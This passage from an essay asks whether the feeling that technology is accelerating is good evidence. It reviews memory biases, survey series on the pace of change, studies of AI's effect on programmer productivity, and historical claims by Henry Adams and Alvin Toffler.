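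Teghil and colleagues propose a different role for memory. They asked participants to recall six words a few minutes after learning them. People who recalled fewer words tended to say that the last ten years had gone faster (a correlation of −0.29), and differences in recall accounted for part of the relation between age and how fast the decade seemed to pass. The researchers suggest that older people take in less new information, and that a decade seems short when they have stored less of it in memory. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they tested each person only once and had not registered their predictions in advance, so they cannot say whether a weaker memory makes time seem to pass faster.

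Time pressure explains this feeling better than most of the other proposed causes. Janssen, Naka and Friedman (2013), in *Why does life appear to speed up as people get older?*, asked 868 people how rushed they were now and how rushed they had been ten years earlier. Comparing the answers across ages, they concluded that people systematically underestimate how rushed they used to be. Anyone who makes this mistake will feel that life has sped up even if it hasn't. But the inference assumes that both generations were equally rushed at the same age, because it compares today's younger people with what older people remember of being that age. If pressure rose during those ten years, the older participants may have remembered correctly.

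People may report this feeling partly because they are repeating a common saying. Landau and Ryu cite a study in which people who knew the common belief that life speeds up with age were more likely to report that time had passed quickly for them. They also suggest that, where being busy is a mark of worth, people may say time flies to seem productive, though nobody has tested this directly.

Many other personal circumstances are linked to how fast the past seems to have gone. Wittmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2015), in *Time Perspective and Emotion Regulation as Predictors of Age-Related Subjective Passage of Time*, surveyed 423 people and found that those who managed their emotions well felt that the last ten years had passed more slowly. Landau and Ryu report that people with children tend to feel that the past went faster. They also trace the complaint that time flies back to Virgil,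 in the first century BCE. We can't learn much about technology from an impression that dates back to ancient Rome and varies today with temperament and family life.

### A model in which each year counts for less

The proportional theory, which the French philosopher Paul Janet put forward in 1877, says that people measure a period against the life they have lived so far. A year is a tenth of a ten-year-old's life but only a sixtieth of a sixty-year-old's. Galam (2024), in *Measuring the Subjective Passage of Time*, turns this into a formula. A year lived at age t counts as 1/t of a subjective unit. Adding up these shrinking years from age t₁ to age t₂, with time treated as continuous, gives a felt length of

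ln(t₂/t₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the ratio of the two ages matters. The years from 6 to 12, 12 to 24, 24 to 48 and 48 to 96 all have the same felt length, because each span doubles the person's age.

The model shows how felt time might distort felt change. Ages 10 to 20 have a felt length of ln 2, or 0.69, and ages 50 to 60 have a felt length of ln 1.2, or 0.18. If ten important inventions appear in every decade, there are about 14 per unit of felt time in the earlier decade and about 55 in the later one. The later decade therefore seems 3.8 times as dense with inventions, though the rate of invention hasn't changed.

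Galam thinks this shrinkage may be too drastic and offers a milder version, in which a year at age t counts as 1/tᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The last column of the table uses a = 0.5, so each year counts in inverse proportion to the square root of age.

| Ages | Felt length, logarithmic model | Apparent density of inventions (ages 10–20 = 1) | The same, with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
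| 20–30 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 30–40 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 40–50 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 50–60 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The distortion would also multiply the effect of ordinary compounding. With growth of 2% a year, compounded continuously, the absolute gain between ages 50 and 60 is e^0.8, or about 2.23, times the gain between ages 10 and 20. If the later decade also feels 3.8 times shorter, the gain per felt year would be about 8.5 times as large, even though the growth rate hasn't risen.

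The surveys fit these predictions badly. Under the logarithmic formula, the last ten years should feel 3.8 times as long to a twenty-year-old as to a sixty-year-old. The last year should feel about 3 times as long, yet surveys find little or no age difference for that period. The formula also predicts that the last decade should feel 2.2 times as long to a thirty-year-old as to a sixty-year-old, but Teghil and colleagues found almost no relation with age among people over thirty. They suggest that one year is such a small part of anybody's life that people don't notice it shrinking. That might reconcile the proportional theory with the results for the last year, but it doesn't explain why age makes so little difference to the last decade after thirty.

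The calculation also assumes that people judge the pace of change by dividing the number of inventions by how long the decade felt, but none of these studies tested whether they do. If James was right about memory, a decade full of memorable inventions should seem long, which would partly offset the crowding.

### What people say about the pace of technology

Surveys of how people experience change are fewer and cruder, and they show no consistent effect of age. In a poll of Americans reported by Fortune (2023), 51% felt overwhelmed by keeping up with technology. Millennials, then roughly 27 to 42 years old, were the most likely to feel overwhelmed, at 57%, while the youngest adults felt this about as often as the older generations. By contrast, in a survey of several countries reported by Ness (2024), an analyst at the market-research firm MetaFacts, each older age group was more likely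 to agree that technology is moving too fast.

*Views of Swedish Elder Care Personnel on Ongoing Digital Transformation* reports that all respondents aged 18 to 24 thought digital technology was spreading too slowly at work, while more than half of those aged 65 to 74 thought the pace was right. Both groups were judging the same change. "Too slow" and "too fast" compare the pace of change with the pace a person would like, so people's answers can shift with age even when the pace stays the same.

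In *How perceiving pace of social change affects loneliness*, Degen and Lang (2026) measured something closer to the feeling of being left behind. They asked people aged 75 and over in Nuremberg whether they had lost touch with the times, found today's way of life difficult and had less and less sympathy for the views of the young. Most did not feel this way. Among the 818 who took part in both rounds, agreement averaged 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 and was weakly correlated with age (0.14).

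None of these surveys asked people to compare the pace of change now with the pace in an earlier period, as premises 1 and 2 do. To judge how reliable such a comparison would be, we have to look at known errors in how people remember the past and reason about growth.

### Errors that distort the comparison

**Telescoping** can make change look faster or slower, depending on its direction. Kosak and Hilbert report that people tend to date remote events too near to the present (forward telescoping) and recent events too far back (backward telescoping). Suppose a new technology entered a woman's life every second year from 2007 to 2025. Five arrived in the ten years to 2016 and five in the ten years after. If she now dates the arrivals of 2013 and 2015 to 2017 and 2018, she will count three in the earlier decade and seven in the later one, and steady change will look like acceleration. The distortion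 shrinks if she also moves arrivals from before 2007 into the earlier decade. If she instead dates a 2017 arrival to 2015, recent change will look slower.

Friedman and Janssen tested whether telescoping might also affect how fast time seems to pass, since it can be a shock to learn that something happened longer ago than one thought. As Jarrett describes the experiment, 49 students and 50 older adults estimated the dates of 12 news events, such as the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003, and then received false feedback that exaggerated or reduced their apparent telescoping. The feedback made no difference to how fast they said time was passing. The experiment did not test whether telescoping affects how fast change seems to happen.

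**The reminiscence bump** usually works against a feeling of acceleration. People recall more personal memories from the ages of about 15 to 30 than from other parts of their lives. A sixty-year-old who judges how much changed in each decade by how much they remember will recall more from their youth than from their fifties, so change should seem to have slowed down. For a 32-year-old, the bump covers the recent past, so the same error makes change seem to have sped up. However, the bump concerns personal memories and may not apply in the same way to memories of technology.

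**Treating the world of one's youth as normal** makes change look faster. Somebody born in 1960 grew up with antibiotics and jet aircraft already in use, so their earliest years seem to have had less invention than they did. Even if technology changes at a steady pace, it also keeps getting further from what they knew in their youth, and somebody who mistakes that distance for speed will think that change is getting faster.

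The best evidence for this habit concerns fear of technology, not how fast it changes. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, showed 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were to blame for the decline of today's youth. About 73% blamed social media and 54% smartphones, but only 5% blamed the radio and 2% novels, both of which had alarmed earlier generations. People were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it. The estimated effect shrank by more than half, but did not disappear, when the researchers accounted for some items being unpopular with nearly everyone. The researchers also told participants that the young appear to be in decline, which probably increased blame overall but is less likely to explain why blame depended on what a person had grown up with.

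**Rosy retrospection**, the tendency to remember events as better than they seemed at the time, has no fixed effect on apparent speed. Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues, who described it in 1997, found that people on holidays and a long cycling trip rated them more favourably afterwards than while they were under way. If a person remembers the past as calmer than it was, the present will look faster. But fond memories can also attach to the inventions of one's youth. Somebody who remembers the Moon landing as magnificent may look at a new phone and conclude that progress has stalled. (The illusion of moral decline, the belief that people are less kind and honest than they used to be, is a related error.)

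**Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate compounding, usually by treating a curve as closer to a straight line than it is. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), showed people the start of a rapidly growing series and asked them to extend it. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), found that people also underestimated how much savings would grow and how high a loan's interest rate was. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

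This bias leads people to expect too little change when they look ahead, and can make steady growth feel like acceleration when they look back. Take again the measure of technology that starts at 100 and grows at 2% a year, compounded continuously, so that it gains 22 points in its first decade. Somebody who expects every later decade to bring another 22 will predict a level of 232 after sixty years, but the true figure is 100 × e^1.2, or 332. Looking back, they will see that each later decade brought more than they expected, with 60 points in the sixth (from 272 to 332) instead of 22. They may reasonably feel that something has sped up, but they have mistaken a constant growth rate for a rising one. The same bias could also lead somebody to dismiss a real runaway in its early years, because they would extend the small first gains in a straight line.

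Some of these errors make change seem faster, some make it seem slower, and some can do either, so a critic can't refute the feeling of acceleration just by naming a bias. Nobody has measured how much each error affects memories of technology, so their combined effect is unknown. Even a proven bias towards acceleration would only make the feeling weaker evidence, and would not show that technology had kept a steady pace. Suppose 80% of older people would report a speed-up if technology had accelerated, and 70% would if it had not. A reader who began with even odds and then heard one such report should raise the probability of acceleration from 50% to about 53%. Asking more people would help little if they all share the same biases. Stronger evidence has to come from something other than memory, just as trials of AI tools get better evidence by timing programmers than by asking them how fast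 they worked.

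## How to check a feeling of acceleration against a record

People can check a feeling of acceleration by comparing the present with records written in the past rather than with their memories of it.

The first step is to restate the impression as a number, because no record could contradict "everything changes faster now". A checkable version would be "I took up three times as many new devices and services in the last ten years as in my thirties". This version requires choosing a period and a rule for what counts. It is important to choose both before looking at the evidence, because someone who chooses the rule afterwards can nearly always find one that confirms the impression.

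The record can be private, such as old bills and diaries, or public, such as the answers people gave to pollsters decades ago. A survey from 1979 measures how people felt about technology then, not the technology itself. Later memories can't alter those answers, so they show whether people at the time also felt that change was accelerating. If they did, the same feeling today is poor evidence that something unusual has begun.

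Surveys from several years allow three comparisons: old people with young people in the same year, people of one age with people who were that age in an earlier year, and one generation with itself as it ages. Each comparison holds only one of survey year, age and birth year constant while the other two vary.

### Why age, year and birth cohort cannot be fully separated

Researchers who study change over time distinguish age, period and cohort effects, which *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines for health and social research. For the feeling of acceleration, an age effect means that people report more of it as they get older, whatever the year. A period effect means that people of all ages report more of it in certain years. A cohort effect means that people born at a certain time report more of it throughout their lives, perhaps because they grew up before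 the internet.

The difficulty is that

birth year = survey year − age,

so nobody can change one of the three and keep the other two fixed. Comparing sixty-year-olds with thirty-year-olds in 2026 also means comparing people born in 1966 with people born in 1996. Suppose two surveys asked whether technology was changing faster than ten years earlier, and these invented percentages said yes:

| Survey year | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
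|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 20% | 40% |
| 2026 | 40% | 60% |

Each of the following explanations fits all four percentages exactly. The figures are percentage points.

| Explanation | Effect of being 30 years older | Effect of a survey 30 years later | Effect of being born 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and year | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Age and birth cohort | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| Year and birth cohort | 0 | +40 | −20 |

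People born in 1966 were 30 in the first survey and 60 in the second, and their share rose by 40 points. That rise could come entirely from their getting older, entirely from the later year, or partly from each. These answers therefore can't show whether the world has changed a great deal or not at all.

More surveys would not help if the trends stayed straight. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that an analyst can add any amount to the slopes for age and cohort, subtract the same amount from the slope for the year, and fit the data equally well. Statistical software will produce a single answer if the analyst adds an assumption, such as that birth cohort has no effect, but the assumption then determines the result, according to *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*. That paper cites a critic's finding that one published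 analysis of this kind could as easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

A survey can still show the sum of the year and cohort trends, which *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* calls the net drift. In the invented survey, the net drift is 20 points, the rise between people of the same age in 1996 and 2026, and it is the same under all three explanations. Sudden jumps and bends are also informative, because trading one straight slope against another can't produce them.

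If only older people report acceleration, and the gap between them and younger people is the same in every survey year, then age is the likely cause. Year and cohort effects could also be present, but only if they cancelled each other out. If all age groups report more acceleration from the same year on, something outside them has changed, because neither aging nor the arrival of a new generation would affect every age group at once. If the feeling is common among thirty-year-olds in one survey and among forty-year-olds ten years later, it is probably specific to that generation.

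A jump at all ages could come from technology or from the news about it. Asking people both about technology in general and about their own work and home would help distinguish the two. A jump only in the answers about technology in general would suggest that the news was responsible.

### What surveys on the pace of change allow

The longest useful series comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked since 1979 whether people agree that "science makes our way of life change too fast". The figures below combine "agree" and "strongly agree". They come from the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) and, from 1992, *Science and Technology*, a report by NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics.

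| Year | Agree | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 53% | National Science Foundation |
| 1985 | 44% | National Science Foundation |
| 1990 | 37% | National Science Foundation |
| 1997 | 36% | National Science Foundation |
| 2004 | 33% | University of Michigan |
| 2006 | 44% | General Social Survey |
| 2010 | 51% | General Social Survey |
| 2012 | 42% | General Social Survey |
| 2014 | 52% | General Social Survey |
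| 2018 | 49% | General Social Survey |
| 2022 | 47% | General Social Survey |

The complaint was less common in 2022 than in 1979, even though home computers, mobile phones and the web spread in between. This feeling can therefore become less common during what most people would call rapid change. The fall doesn't show that technology slowed down, since "too fast" also depends on the pace people want.

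NCSES highlights a later rise, from an average of 41% in 1995–2012 to 50% in 2014–2022. But the largest step, from 33% to 44%, came between 2004 and 2006, when the question moved to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. Within that survey, agreement rose by only 3 points between 2006 and 2022. It rose by 10 points between 2012 and 2014 alone, so the long-term rise is smaller than the change that can occur from one survey to the next.

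The answers by age are a better test. They come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2008) and from the National Science Board's tables for 2016 and 2018.

| Age | 2006 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 33% | 56% | 52% |
| 25–34 | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| 35–44 | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 45–54 | 41% | 51% | 49% |
| 55–64 | 40% | 51% | 46% |
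| 65 and over | 52% | 57% | 50% |

In 2006, the oldest group was 19 points more likely than the youngest to feel that life changes too fast. Ten years later the gap had almost vanished, and by 2018 the youngest were slightly ahead. The 2006 figures alone might therefore suggest that old age causes the feeling, but the later figures don't fit an age effect that holds in every year. The feeling also didn't become more common at every age, since the share hardly changed among people aged 25 to 44. The youngest group contained only 157, 115 and 94 people in the three years, which gives margins of error of roughly 7, 9 and 10 points. The rise in that group is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

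Demo Memo's *Science Makes Our Way of Life Change Too Fast* (2017), a blog post using the same survey, followed generations instead. Between 2006 and 2016, agreement rose from 40% to 48% among millennials, from 43% to 49% among baby boomers and from 53% to 68% among people born before them. Growing older can't be the whole explanation, because agreement in the whole population rose by 7 points. If aging were the only cause, overall agreement would have stayed about level as younger people replaced older ones. But the result depends heavily on the years chosen. Overall agreement was slightly lower in 2012 than in 2006, so a comparison ending in 2012 would have shown no overall rise.

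The form of a survey question can affect the results more than the passage of time does. When the Pew Research Center (2023) asked whether science was changing our way of life too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 33% chose "too quickly". That is 14 points below the General Social Survey's figure from the year before, most likely because Pew offered a middle answer. Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026) repeats several of the 2023 questions but not this one, so it can't show whether that share has changed.

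The most recent survey suggests that people have become more comfortable with change, but part or all of the shift may come from a change in survey method. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, reports in *Americans’ Evolving Views on Science* (2025) that the share of people who agree that science makes our way of life change too fast fell from 41% in 1998 to 29% in September 2025. The earlier date is probably a misprint for 1988, the only year listed in the documentation for the General Social Survey's *scichng* item, a slightly different statement beginning "One trouble with science". In 1988, 41% of those who gave an opinion on that item agreed. Interviewers asked the old question face to face, whereas 94% of the 2025 sample answered online, and people tend to agree more readily with a statement when somebody reads it to them.

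The complaint that AI is advancing too quickly is very common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of American adults held this view, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later. The drop between the YouGov polls is not good evidence of a rapid change of mood, because the early May answers add up to 100%, while the later ones leave 12% of people without an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 75% in *Americans and AI 2026*, 71% in the first YouGov poll and 74% in the second.

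In the later YouGov poll, a majority of every age group also said "too quickly", so old age alone doesn't explain unease about AI. All three polls date from the first half of 2026, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show a rise in unease. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That result depends on what they expected, and people usually underestimate even steady exponential growth.

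The widest survey is the least useful for checking a feeling of acceleration. Ipsos' *Reacting to Change* reports that 85% of people across 50 markets said in 2024 that the world was changing too fast. Ipsos' *Global Trends* (2024) comments that this has always been true, though it feels truer now. If people have always said so, their saying it again is almost no evidence about the present.

### A model study: the illusion of moral decline

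None of these surveys includes a plain question about the present that pollsters could repeat for decades, such as how many new devices a person learned to use in the past year. Research on the belief that people have become less kind and honest shows how useful such questions can be.

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) began with 177 survey questions that asked Americans to compare present morality with the past, the same kind of comparison that the lifetime argument relies on. Pollsters had put these questions to 220,772 people between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morality had declined. The proportion who said so was no higher in recent surveys than in old ones. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave a very similar result.

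If morality had been declining for seventy years, people's descriptions of their own time should have become steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 questions about the present that pollsters had put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Each question had been asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. Many were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers, so people were describing the present in much the same way throughout, even though they kept saying that things had got worse.

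The two psychologists also asked people to rate how kind, honest, nice and good others were at different dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sample of 347 Americans, the average rating was 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants reported a larger total decline, but over a longer period, and the decline per year was about the same at every age. The same calculation applies to technology. If a sixty-year-old has seen twice as much change as a thirty-year-old, both have seen the same average amount per year.

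Their explanation combines two biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour, and the media report more of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, the apparent decline should shrink or disappear when people judge those they know well, because they hear plenty of good things about them. It should also disappear for the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time to fade.

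Both predictions held up. A sample of 283 people thought that people in general had become worse since 2005, but that the individuals they knew personally had improved. In another sample of 387 people, the average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the birth year itself. It then dropped to 4.96 for the year they turned 20 and to 4.27 for 2021. Participants of different ages were judging different calendar years, but on average they placed the start of the decline around their own birth.

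Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that they had to rely on old questions written for other purposes, some of them vague about which values or which past they meant, and that their own experiments included only Americans. They also acknowledge that the experiments show only that the two biases could produce the illusion, and that other causes may contribute.

*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* offers a rival account of memory, arguing that people project their present selves onto the past. Well-read adults, for example, imagine that all children used to be well read, and so think that today's children have declined. Consistent with this, people high in a negative trait such as narcissism believed less strongly that the young were getting worse in that respect. Fading bad memories alone would not predict that pattern. The two accounts differ on what causes the illusion, but both attribute it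 to unreliable memory of the past.

The result for morality doesn't apply to technology, because it depended on finding no trend in descriptions of the present, and a series of questions about new devices, jobs and habits might well show a real trend. But researchers could use the same design, asking people of different ages how fast technology changed in each decade, including decades before they were born. If thirty-year-olds dated the start of the acceleration to about 2000 and sixty-year-olds to about 1970, the starting point would depend on the observer's age. If both groups named the same decade, their agreement would be hard to explain by memory alone.

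### A trial in which the feeling had the wrong sign

For AI, the closest test covers a few months instead of a lifetime. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

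The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because this was random, the tasks that allowed AI were not systematically easier or harder than the others. The programmers reported their working time after each task and usually recorded their screens. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025.

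The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| The programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Their estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers felt that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the work had taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

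The programmers' own reports on each task, compared between the two groups of tasks assigned by coin toss, contradicted the overall impression they gave at the end. Even over a few months, people can be wrong about whether their work sped up or slowed down, and these programmers had a financial interest in knowing how long their work takes. A comparison across forty years leaves far more room for errors of memory.

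The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 models on mature projects that the programmers already knew extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. It therefore does not show that today's AI tools fail to help. Becker and colleagues stress that the result may not apply to other settings or later models.

METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

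The estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three. AI then saves 31% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 7 hours out of 70, or 10%.

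METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI had probably sped up programmers by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can legitimately differ, because somebody might use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day even though the chart is worth very little to the project.

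The respondents also compared the present with the past, as the lifetime argument does, but over a much shorter period. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the first two figures are consistent with what people had said in surveys at the time. This is some evidence that the respondents remembered accurately, but the earlier surveys were also self-reports, so any error in judging one's own output would appear in both.

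METR's survey also calls for caution because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Anthropic staff's reports of twelvefold productivity need the same kind of check. Even so, we can't subtract 40 points from every later self-report on the basis of the first trial, because the people, tasks and tools were different.

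### A self-test with invented numbers

A reader can do a modest version of these checks. Suppose a man born in 1966 feels that technology is entering his life faster and faster. Before looking anything up, he decides to count every device, program or online service that was new to him and that he then used weekly for at least three months. From memory, he counts 4 in 1996–2005, 6 in 2006–2015 and 14 in 2016–2025.

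His remembered counts rise by 50% and then by 133%. The growth rate itself goes up, so his memory does indicate acceleration.

He then goes through his receipts, bank statements, photographs and emails, applying the same rule.

| | 1996–2005 | 2006–2015 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Found in records | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Years with surviving records | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Estimate for the full decade | 15 | 15 | 15 |

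The records contain five things from the first decade that he had forgotten, six from the second and only one from the third. With these added, the counts still rise, but by 33% and then 25%, so the growth rate falls slightly and the acceleration disappears.

Records are biased too, because people lose old papers. His papers survive for only six years of the first decade, eight of the second and all ten of the third. If the missing years were like the others, the full counts would be 9 ÷ 0.6, 12 ÷ 0.8 and 15 ÷ 1, which all equal 15. The loss of older papers could therefore explain the whole rise from 9 to 15.

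Finally, he asks other people to do the same. Ten acquaintances in their thirties average 16 for 2016–2025, close to his own 15, so his age has probably not distorted his count much. He also asks ten people born around 1946, who were in their fifties in 1996–2005, as he was in 2016–2025. Their records for that decade average 14 after the same correction, and with so few people, the difference from his 15 could easily be chance. If they had averaged 5, he would have had evidence that people in their fifties now take up new technology much faster than people of that age did twenty years earlier. He still could not have said how much of the difference came from the decade and how much from their generation.

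## What one lifetime can show about the course of technology

If the man in the self-test had kept every receipt, he would know how much new technology he took up in sixty years. But to make the lifetime argument, he would have to infer from those years where technology as a whole is going, and for that purpose his life is a single sample.

A lifetime is a short sample of history from one country. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports that life expectancy at birth rose by 8.4 years in the United States and 15.5 years in Japan between 1961 and 2015. An American and a Japanese person of the same age could therefore reasonably disagree about how fast medicine had progressed. Asking a million more people of that age in either country would add little, because they have all lived through the same decades. Their experience also ends at the present,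 so it can't show how current trends will turn out.

### Three curves that look alike for sixty years

An S-shaped curve begins like an exponential one, is steepest in the middle and then levels off at a ceiling. The share of homes with a telephone has to follow something like it, since it can't exceed 100%. Over a single lifetime, the middle of an S-shaped curve is hard to tell from an exponential curve, or from a superexponential one. The table compares three invented measures of technology that stand at 100 when a person is born and at 332 when that person turns sixty. With t as the person's age in years, the formulas are:

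- S-shaped: 500 / (1 + 4e^(−0.03446t)), with a ceiling of 500
- exponential: 100 × e^(0.02t)
- superexponential: 100 × (120 / (120 − t))^1.7312, which reaches infinity at t = 120

| Age | S-shaped | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years before birth | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Birth | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 166 | 149 | 137 |
| 40 | 249 | 223 | 202 |
| 60 | 332 | 332 | 332 |
| 80 | 399 | 495 | 670 |
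| 100 | 443 | 739 | 2,224 |

Between birth and age sixty, the S-shaped and superexponential curves both stay within about 13% of the exponential one, but their growth rates move in opposite directions. The rate falls from 2.8% to 1.2% a year on the S-shaped curve and rises from 1.4% to 2.9% on the superexponential one. A person living through any of the three would report that more had changed recently than in their early years. Even on the S-shaped curve, where the growth rate more than halves, the last twenty years add 83 points, compared with 66 in the first twenty.

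Exact yearly figures plotted on a logarithmic scale would distinguish the curves, but memory is far too imprecise for this. An older record also helps if the same process was already under way, because sixty years before the person's birth the superexponential measure was more than three times as high as the S-shaped one. Without such records, the person has to wait for more evidence or find a reason to expect a limit to growth.

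It is risky to predict where growth will level off from only part of a curve. Fisher and Severini recount how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he offered the figure only as a rough illustration. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Even if one technology levels off, technology as a whole may not. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but he argues that each is replaced by one that grows faster, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Modis replies that the total may itself be in the middle of a larger S-shaped curve. One lifetime of evidence can't settle which of them is right.

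### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

The American historian Henry Adams, born in 1838, made the lifetime argument at the start of the twentieth century. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, Adams (1904) recalled that before the age of six he had seen four impossibilities come true: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. To measure the change since then, he used coal. By his rough estimate, the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

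Doubling every ten years means a constant growth rate of about 7% a year, so the coal figures show no acceleration in the sense used here. Adams inferred acceleration by supposing that doubling had taken longer in earlier times, perhaps 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century. He wrote that the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself, but he could not show that growth had accelerated without figures for the earlier periods, which he did not have.

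Henry Adams expected that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. In a 1909 essay, included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he calculated when thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917. The next would last about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

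The calculation is meaningless because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months and the electric phase lasts 60, or five years. The electric phase would then have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. So it is a coincidence that Altman announced the takeoff in 2025.

Adams also allowed that thought might settle into a long stationary period. Neither outcome followed. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power from coal by 1,024 between 1900 and 2000. World coal output rose less than tenfold, and better engines did not come close to making up the difference. But Adams was partly right about the direction. American output per hour of work grew by 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1920 and by 2.8% a year over the next fifty years, according to Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*. The growth rate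 rose by one percentage point after Adams wrote and then stopped rising.

### Toffler and the 800th lifetime

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that the widespread "feeling" that things were moving faster was accurate. Gioia reports in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the book sold at least six million copies, so many readers presumably recognised the feeling. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves, only the last two included electric motors, and most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th.

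The economist Kenneth Boulding thought he had been born in roughly the middle of human history, because almost as much had happened since his birth as before it. Under long, steady exponential growth, someone in any earlier century could have said the same, because half of everything that has ever accumulated dates from the last doubling time. If the world's output had always grown by 2% a year, for example, people would have produced half of all goods in the last 35 years.

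Toffler recognized that change is hard to measure and that the choice of events and intervals matters, but some of his evidence still suffers from that choice. He cited a study by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, which found that electrical appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took 34 years on average to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took only eight. But an appliance launched in 1950 that needed 34 years would have peaked in 1984, long after the study. The later group could therefore include only appliances that had peaked quickly or seemed to have.

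His figures for travel have a different flaw, because they combine vehicles for ordinary travellers with vehicles for a few test pilots and astronauts. They start with the camel caravan at 8 miles per hour and the English mail coach at 10, pass 100 with the steam trains of the 1880s and 400 with the aircraft of 1938, and end with space capsules at 18,000. Toffler wrote that on a graph the line for the past generation would leap off the page. Passengers first flew in the Boeing 707, at close to the speed of sound, in 1958. Modica (2017) notes in *Productivity and progress* that long-distance travel for consumers has become no faster since the first modern jets. Except for the few who later flew on Concorde, passenger speed followed an S-shaped curve that had levelled off twelve years before Toffler's book appeared.

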